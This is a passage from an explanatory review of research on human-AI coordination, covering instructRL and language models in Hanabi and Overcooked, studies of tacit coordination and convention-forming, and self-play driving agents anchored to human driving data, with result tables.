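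Hu and Sadigh combined the trial results for the color and rank agents, so the results don't show whether uninformed people coordinated better with one than the other. A human clone used as the anchor would have favored whichever convention was more common in the data. With a written instruction, whoever writes it chooses the convention, and the partner has to be told about that choice.

Cross-play between programs gave almost no indication of how badly uninformed people would do. The ordinary Q-learning agent had seen no instruction either, yet it averaged more than 21 points with each of the two instructed agents. Unlike a person, all three agents had developed from the same off-belief policy, so they shared many habits, such as concentrating their hints on the newest card.

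### Language models as players

In 2023, the language model could have only a small role in this method. GPT-J could not work out when to quit in Say-Select, and Hu and Sadigh wrote that even the largest models of the time could not play Hanabi at a human level. By 2026, researchers could compare many language models that played whole games themselves.

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* tested 17 models in teams of two to five copies of the same model, with ten games for each team size. One prompt gave only the basic state of the game. Another added a list of what each card could still be, general strategy advice and a request to reason step by step about probabilities. Models that reason at length before answering generally averaged above 13 points, and the others below 10. The best models scored about 15 to 18, while experienced people score about 18 to 23, according to the paper. These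 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

The scores can't be compared with instructRL's, because teams that lost all their lives kept their points. Such choices can change scores a lot. DeepSeek-R1 scored 14.2 in two-player games here and 5.43 in the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, where a lost game counted as zero and the partner was a human proxy rather than a copy of the model.

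The wording of the prompt also changed how the models played. With the basic prompt, OpenAI's o4-mini discarded only when the team had run out of hint tokens, but with the longer prompt it discarded more often. Different models also developed different strategies from the same prompt. So if a person describes a convention to a language model and lets it play, its behavior in situations the description doesn't cover may depend on the model and the wording of the prompt. InstructRL instead uses reinforcement learning to find actions that score well in those situations.

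The strategies were partly compatible, however. Replacing one o4-mini player in a five-player team with the stronger Grok-3-mini raised the average score by about 1.7 points. The comparison covered only one pair of models, and all the partners were language models.

#### Real-time play with people

Real-time games add another difficulty, because a language model may still be reasoning when the moment to act has passed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, tested this by having each model play 20 games alone in a hard version of *Overcooked*. Models with fewer than 20 billion parameters responded quickly but achieved almost nothing. Larger models chose better actions but often acted so late that they lost more points for missed orders than they earned. All the models did worse than a simple program with fixed rules.

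Their solution, DPT-Agent, uses that kind of program to choose its moment-to-moment actions. In the background, a language model analyzes the game's history, describes the partner's habits and plans in words, and updates a set of guidelines. It then turns these into code that changes the program's rules. The agent can therefore keep cooking while the language model runs. Zhang and colleagues report that DPT-Agent got higher scores and ratings with human partners than other language-model agents did.

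*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) moves the reasoning into a decision tree that predicts the partner's next action and takes it into account. If a soup is ready and the person seems likely to deliver it, the agent starts on onions for the next pot. With human partners, the full method was compared only with two reduced versions of itself. It had the highest average reward in all five kitchens, though not every difference was statistically significant. The result supports predicting the partner's actions, but it doesn't show that this approach beats training with a clone of human players.

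*Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?* (2026) uses language models to supply a different kind of prior, a weighted graph of which agents should coordinate with which. Small models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, produce the graph from descriptions of what each agent observes, and the graph becomes part of the network that the agents train. The paper reports that this improves coordination. Unlike the prior in instructRL, the graph does not express a convention that a person has chosen.

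### Whose conventions does a language model assume?

Language models learn from human writing, so their unprompted choices might match people's. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested this with 28 questions that have no right answer. Players have to choose the same option as someone they can't communicate with. Each of more than 20 models answered every question 90 times, with the options in three different orders, and the team compared the results with earlier experiments on people in Amsterdam and Nottingham.

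The main measure is the chance that two randomly chosen players pick the same option, multiplied by the number of options. When the instructions explicitly asked players to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. The models tended to choose options that were central in some way or came early in the list, while people also drew on cultural associations. Longer reasoning did not help, and one model often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list.

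Asking the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their scores to the human level or above. But the score measures how often the models agree with one another, so they could score perfectly by all choosing an option that hardly any person would choose. Agents trained with other-play similarly agree on Hanabi conventions that people don't use.

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) paired people directly with models in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*. One partner described an abstract figure made of geometric shapes, and the other had to find it among ten. They played 50 rounds, swapping roles each round. Each figure came up five times, so the pair could develop names for the figures. The first experiment used GPT-5 and kept data from 109 participants, who did not know whether their partner was a person.

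| Pair | Accuracy, first ten rounds | Accuracy, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% |

Pairs of people and pairs of GPT-5 copies developed different conventions. People usually compared a figure to something familiar, such as an ice skater, and their descriptions shrank from 20 words to 6. Only 5% of the messages between GPT-5 copies relied mainly on such comparisons. Most included detailed geometry, and their average length barely changed, from 58 words to 56. When people were paired with GPT-5, they often proposed short names that it did not adopt.

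In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its messages very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Its messages became as short as people's, and 59% of its partners thought it was human, up from 12% with the original prompt. Accuracy improved only slightly and stayed well below that of human pairs. The instruction changed the style of the descriptions, but the partners still seemed to interpret the figures differently.

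InstructRL depends less on such shared interpretations, because its Hanabi instructions name the exact action that should follow a hint. When the shorter wording left out the meaning of a rank hint, the language model supplied a rule that no one had intended. The reward could correct this mistake because playing the wrong card loses lives. But the reward cannot correct a misreading that earns as much as the reading the person meant.

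## Simulated driving anchored to human traffic

Drivers coordinate with strangers, often by unwritten rules. When two lanes merge, each driver has to judge who will go first, how large a gap the other expects and how quickly the other will react. A car that follows a different custom from the cars around it may cause a crash. An agent trained by self-play may settle on either side of the road, or pass other cars more closely than people would tolerate, because the only drivers it meets react exactly as it does.

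Lerer and Peysakhovich showed on a small grid that a few observations can settle which side an agent drives on, but all of their drivers were programs. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, used recordings of real traffic. Their method, human-regularized PPO (HR-PPO), trains agents through ordinary self-play but penalizes them for departing from a policy trained to imitate human drivers.

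### Half an hour of human driving

The agents drive in Nocturne, a two-dimensional simulator that uses scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which Waymo's cars recorded on public roads. Each scene lasts nine seconds and averages about 12 vehicles. The first second provides context, and the agents then choose an acceleration and a steering angle ten times a second. Every vehicle starts where the real one was and must come within two meters of the real one's last recorded position.

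A vehicle earns one point for reaching that position, and nothing else affects the reward. A vehicle that hits another or leaves the road disappears from the scene and can no longer earn the point. Cornelisse and Vinitsky left out rewards for keeping a distance or obeying traffic rules because they wanted these habits to come from the human data.

These data come from 200 scenes, or 30 minutes of driving. The researchers used only the recording car's path, since its sensors located other vehicles less precisely. The recordings contain positions rather than pedal and steering movements, so the researchers inferred the actions with a simple model of a car and rounded them to 651 combinations. Because of these approximations, the recording car reached its goal only 78% of the time and left the road 9.2% of the time when the researchers replayed the rounded actions in a sample of 2,000 scenes.

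The clone reproduced 97% to 99% of the recorded actions. But on its own, it reached fewer than half of its goals in new scenes, because small errors led it into situations the recordings did not cover.

HR-PPO minimizes a weighted sum of a reinforcement learning loss and a KL penalty, the same objective that the Hanabi challenge later used for its human proxies. (The paper's appendix defines the first term as a quantity to maximize, so the KL term there needs a minus sign.) One policy controls all the vehicles during training. Of nine values of the weight lambda between 0.001 and 0.2, 0.06 worked best overall.

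### Among copies and among recorded drivers

Cornelisse and Vinitsky tested the agents on 10,000 new scenes. In one test, the same policy controlled every vehicle. In the other, it controlled one randomly chosen vehicle while the rest repeated their recorded movements.

| Agent | Other vehicles | Reached goal | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | Copies | 49.2% | 15.5% | 14.1% |
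| Clone | Recorded | 44.0% | 19.1% | 14.4% |
| Plain self-play | Copies | 85.7% | 5.9% | 8.9% |
| Plain self-play | Recorded | 67.4% | 7.0% | 27.3% |
| HR-PPO | Copies | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| HR-PPO | Recorded | 76.3% | 9.3% | 14.7% |

The two self-play methods did about equally well when driving among copies of themselves. Among recorded drivers, the penalty nearly halved the collision rate, but HR-PPO left the road more often. Cornelisse and Vinitsky found that this problem grew with lambda, because the agents also imitated some of the clone's bad actions. The 93% success rate and 3% collision rate in the paper's abstract come from self-play on the 200 training scenes.

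The penalty may also reduce performance in self-play more than the table shows. In a smaller experiment with 50 scenes and ten training runs per method, plain self-play reached 93.6% of its goals with a 3.3% collision rate, while HR-PPO reached 91.1% with a 5.0% collision rate. Both differences are nearly three times their standard errors.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky also trained agents directly among recorded drivers, with the same penalty. In recorded traffic, these agents reached 72.7% of their goals, compared with 76.3% for HR-PPO, which trains agents through self-play. Cornelisse and Vinitsky present this difference as an advantage of self-play, but the HR-PPO agents also collided more, at 14.7% compared with 11.4%.

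The penalty made the most difference where vehicles had to share space. In the training scenes, 73% of vehicles could reach their goal without crossing another vehicle's path. Among vehicles whose paths crossed at least one other, plain self-play agents collided with recorded drivers between 40% and 65% of the time. HR-PPO's collision rate with recorded drivers stayed within about five to eight percentage points of its rate with copies of itself.

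### How closely the agents drove like people

With lambda at 0.06, HR-PPO's paths deviated 59% less from the human paths than those of plain self-play, measured by comparing positions at each moment. The average error was 64% lower for speed, 47% lower for acceleration and about three quarters lower for steering. However, the HR-PPO agents reached about 1% fewer goals and left the road slightly more often. These results come from the training scenes, with the agents controlling every vehicle.

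The two methods earned similar rewards throughout training, but without the penalty, the policy's KL divergence from the clone kept growing, while HR-PPO's stayed small. Bakhtin and colleagues had seen the same drift in Diplomacy agents that started from human play. Here, the agents trained without the penalty started from scratch, and nothing in the reward encouraged them to drive like humans.

### What replayed drivers cannot test

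Recorded traffic is realistic, efficient to use and identical in every test, which *DriveE2E* (2025) lists as advantages of its replay-based benchmark. Replay can also help in training. *DriveMLP* (2026) rewards a car for following a human driver's path, and argues that this path would stop being a valid reference if the surrounding vehicles reacted when the car left it.

Replayed cars can't react to the agent, which is a serious weakness in a test of coordination. Suppose an agent reaches an intersection two seconds earlier than the person did. A real driver might see it and brake, but a replayed car continues along its recorded path and may hit it. Replay can also hide an agent's mistakes. An agent that hesitates might leave a real driver unsure who should go first, but a replayed car carries on. Replay therefore measures how well an agent fits in with what people did on one occasion, not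 whether the agent and a person can adjust to each other.

The test also favors driving that stays close to human driving, which is what the penalty trains. A car that exactly retraces its recorded path never collides in this test, so an agent can improve its result by staying close to that path, even if it hasn't learned to anticipate other drivers. Cornelisse and Vinitsky acknowledge that their replayed drivers do not react, and suggest tests with reactive programs or with people driving in virtual reality.

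Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* how much the choice of traffic can matter. They tested several drivers in 1,000 crowded scenes with different kinds of traffic, and scored each drive from 0 to 100 for safety, success and quality. One driver had learned by plain self-play, and another was SMART, a model that learned from recordings of human driving to predict the movements of all the vehicles in a scene.

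| Driver tested | Rule-based traffic | Self-play traffic | SMART traffic | Recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 46.7 | 59.5 | 48.5 | 38.8 |
| SMART | 27.7 | 33.3 | 36.2 | 37.7 |

The self-play driver led by 12 to 26 points in traffic that reacts but by only one point in recorded traffic, probably because an imitation model stays closer to the recorded path. The self-play driver also scored at least 11 points more among vehicles trained like itself than in rule-based, SMART or recorded traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that such drivers overfit to their training partners, as agents did in Hanabi and Diplomacy. They did not test an agent with a human anchor.

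Other researchers are trying to make simulated traffic respond more like human drivers. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the rule-based vehicles in a common driving benchmark with learned ones. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) tests how learned traffic responds when a car departs from its recorded path.

### A large traffic model as the anchor

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) replaced the small clone with CAT-K, a version of SMART trained further on the results of its own driving. This anchor has 3.2 million parameters and was trained on about 500,000 scenes. Its input includes every vehicle and that vehicle's past movements. The agent is a network about one fiftieth of the size, and its input covers only its current surroundings within 50 meters.

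The team measured realism with a standard Waymo test, which compares speeds, distances between vehicles and positions on the road in the simulation with those in the recordings. They also measured how far, on average, the closest of several simulated attempts was from the human path.

| Method | Realism, from 0 to 1 | Distance from the human path |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 0.710 | 12.7 m |
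| HR-PPO | 0.716 | 12.3 m |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 4.1 m |
| CAT-K, the anchor itself | 0.766 | 1.5 m |

In this comparison, HR-PPO's clone had also learned from the full dataset, so the amount of human data does not explain SPACeR's lead. One difference is that SPACeR's anchor could influence training more strongly. SPACeR worked with penalty weights up to 1, while weights above 0.01 made training with the clone unstable. SPACeR's larger anchor model probably gives more sensible probabilities in the unfamiliar situations that self-play creates.

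With the stronger anchor, the agents no longer needed a reward for reaching a goal. Realism rose slightly when they were trained with only the KL penalty and the penalties for crashes and leaving the road. Chang and colleagues also tried rewarding the agent for each action that was likely under the anchor. Used alone, this reward made the agents less varied and did not improve overall realism.

The anchor's size mattered little. An anchor with 0.3 million parameters and a realism score of only 0.636 still produced an agent that scored 0.732. Using a model that receives the whole scene as input and has learned to recover from its own errors seems to help, but the comparison with HR-PPO changed too many things at once to separate their effects.

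The large model adds computation during training because it has to evaluate every situation. After training, the agent runs without it and simulates about 212 scenes per second, compared with 22.5 for SMART.

Higher realism does not necessarily mean better coordination. In one scene, the real driver turned into a parking lot and the SPACeR agent safely drove straight on, but the agent scored low for its use of the road. Chang and colleagues also tested 38 driving programs in traffic made up of their agents. The results matched those from replay less closely than results from CAT-K traffic did. The team took this as a sign of more realistic reactions, but unrealistic traffic could also weaken the match.

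### A small clone with far more practice

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) returned to a small clone and trained the agents for 20 billion steps instead of 140 million. A faster simulator let them do this in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card, using up to 50,000 scenes. They also added a one-point penalty for colliding or leaving the road.

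The test used 10,000 new scenes, this time with the agents controlling the recording car. A collision counts as the agent's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the agent was moving toward it. Success means reaching the goal without colliding or leaving the road.

| Human driving used | Collisions among copies | At-fault collisions, recorded traffic | Left the road, recorded traffic | Success, recorded traffic |
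|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Anchoring agents to half an hour of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and using 60 times as much data did not reduce them further. The remaining collisions were also less severe. The share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. SMART, after closed-loop training on 52 days of driving, caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes.

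But the overall success rate barely changed with 30 minutes of data, because the anchored agents left the road and got hit by other vehicles more often. Collisions that were not the agent's fault rose from 0.6% to 1.3%. The use of recorded traffic may be partly responsible, since a recorded car does not brake when the agent drives more slowly than the human driver did.

The variety of training scenes mattered more than the anchor. With the same 30-minute clone, at-fault collisions fell from 14% after training on 10 scenes to 0.7% after training on 50,000.

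The anchored agents took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 seconds for plain self-play. Each step of delay makes the goal reward worth 1% less in training, so arriving 2.6 seconds later reduces its value by about 23%. The penalty was therefore strong enough to make the agents give up some reward to drive at a more human pace, rather than only break ties between equally rewarded behaviors. Realism rose from 0.680 to 0.725, a larger gain over plain self-play than SPACeR's, but the two studies differ too much to rank the anchors.

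Cornelisse and colleagues also ran tests with traffic that reacts, using the 200 scenes where the most paths crossed. The traffic consisted of rule-based cars that follow their lane and keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The table shows at-fault collision rates, with standard errors of about 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points.

| Training scenes | Human driving used | Recorded traffic | Rule-based traffic |
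|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | None | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 30 minutes | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 50,000 | None | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 50,000 | 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |

The anchor clearly helped in recorded traffic, but in reactive traffic it helped less in one comparison and not at all in the other. Some of the gain in recorded traffic may therefore come from matching the recordings rather than from coordinating better. The rule-based cars don't react like people either, so only a test with human drivers could show how large the real benefit is, and none of these studies included one.

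### Taking an anchor to another city

An anchor trained on one population's driving may not suit another's. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a clone on driving in Boston and adapted it to Singapore, where people drive on the left. They used the clone as both the starting policy and the anchor for self-play on Singapore's roads. During training, they used a map, speed limits and traffic density, but no recordings of Singapore drivers.

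The success rate rose from 42% to over 90%, and realism, measured against recorded Singapore traffic, rose from 0.679 to about 0.765. The map gives the direction of each lane, so the agent can learn to drive on the left despite its Boston anchor. But the map doesn't show how large a gap local drivers expect when they merge. Where Singapore's customs differ from Boston's and both work equally well, the penalty pushes the agent toward Boston's.
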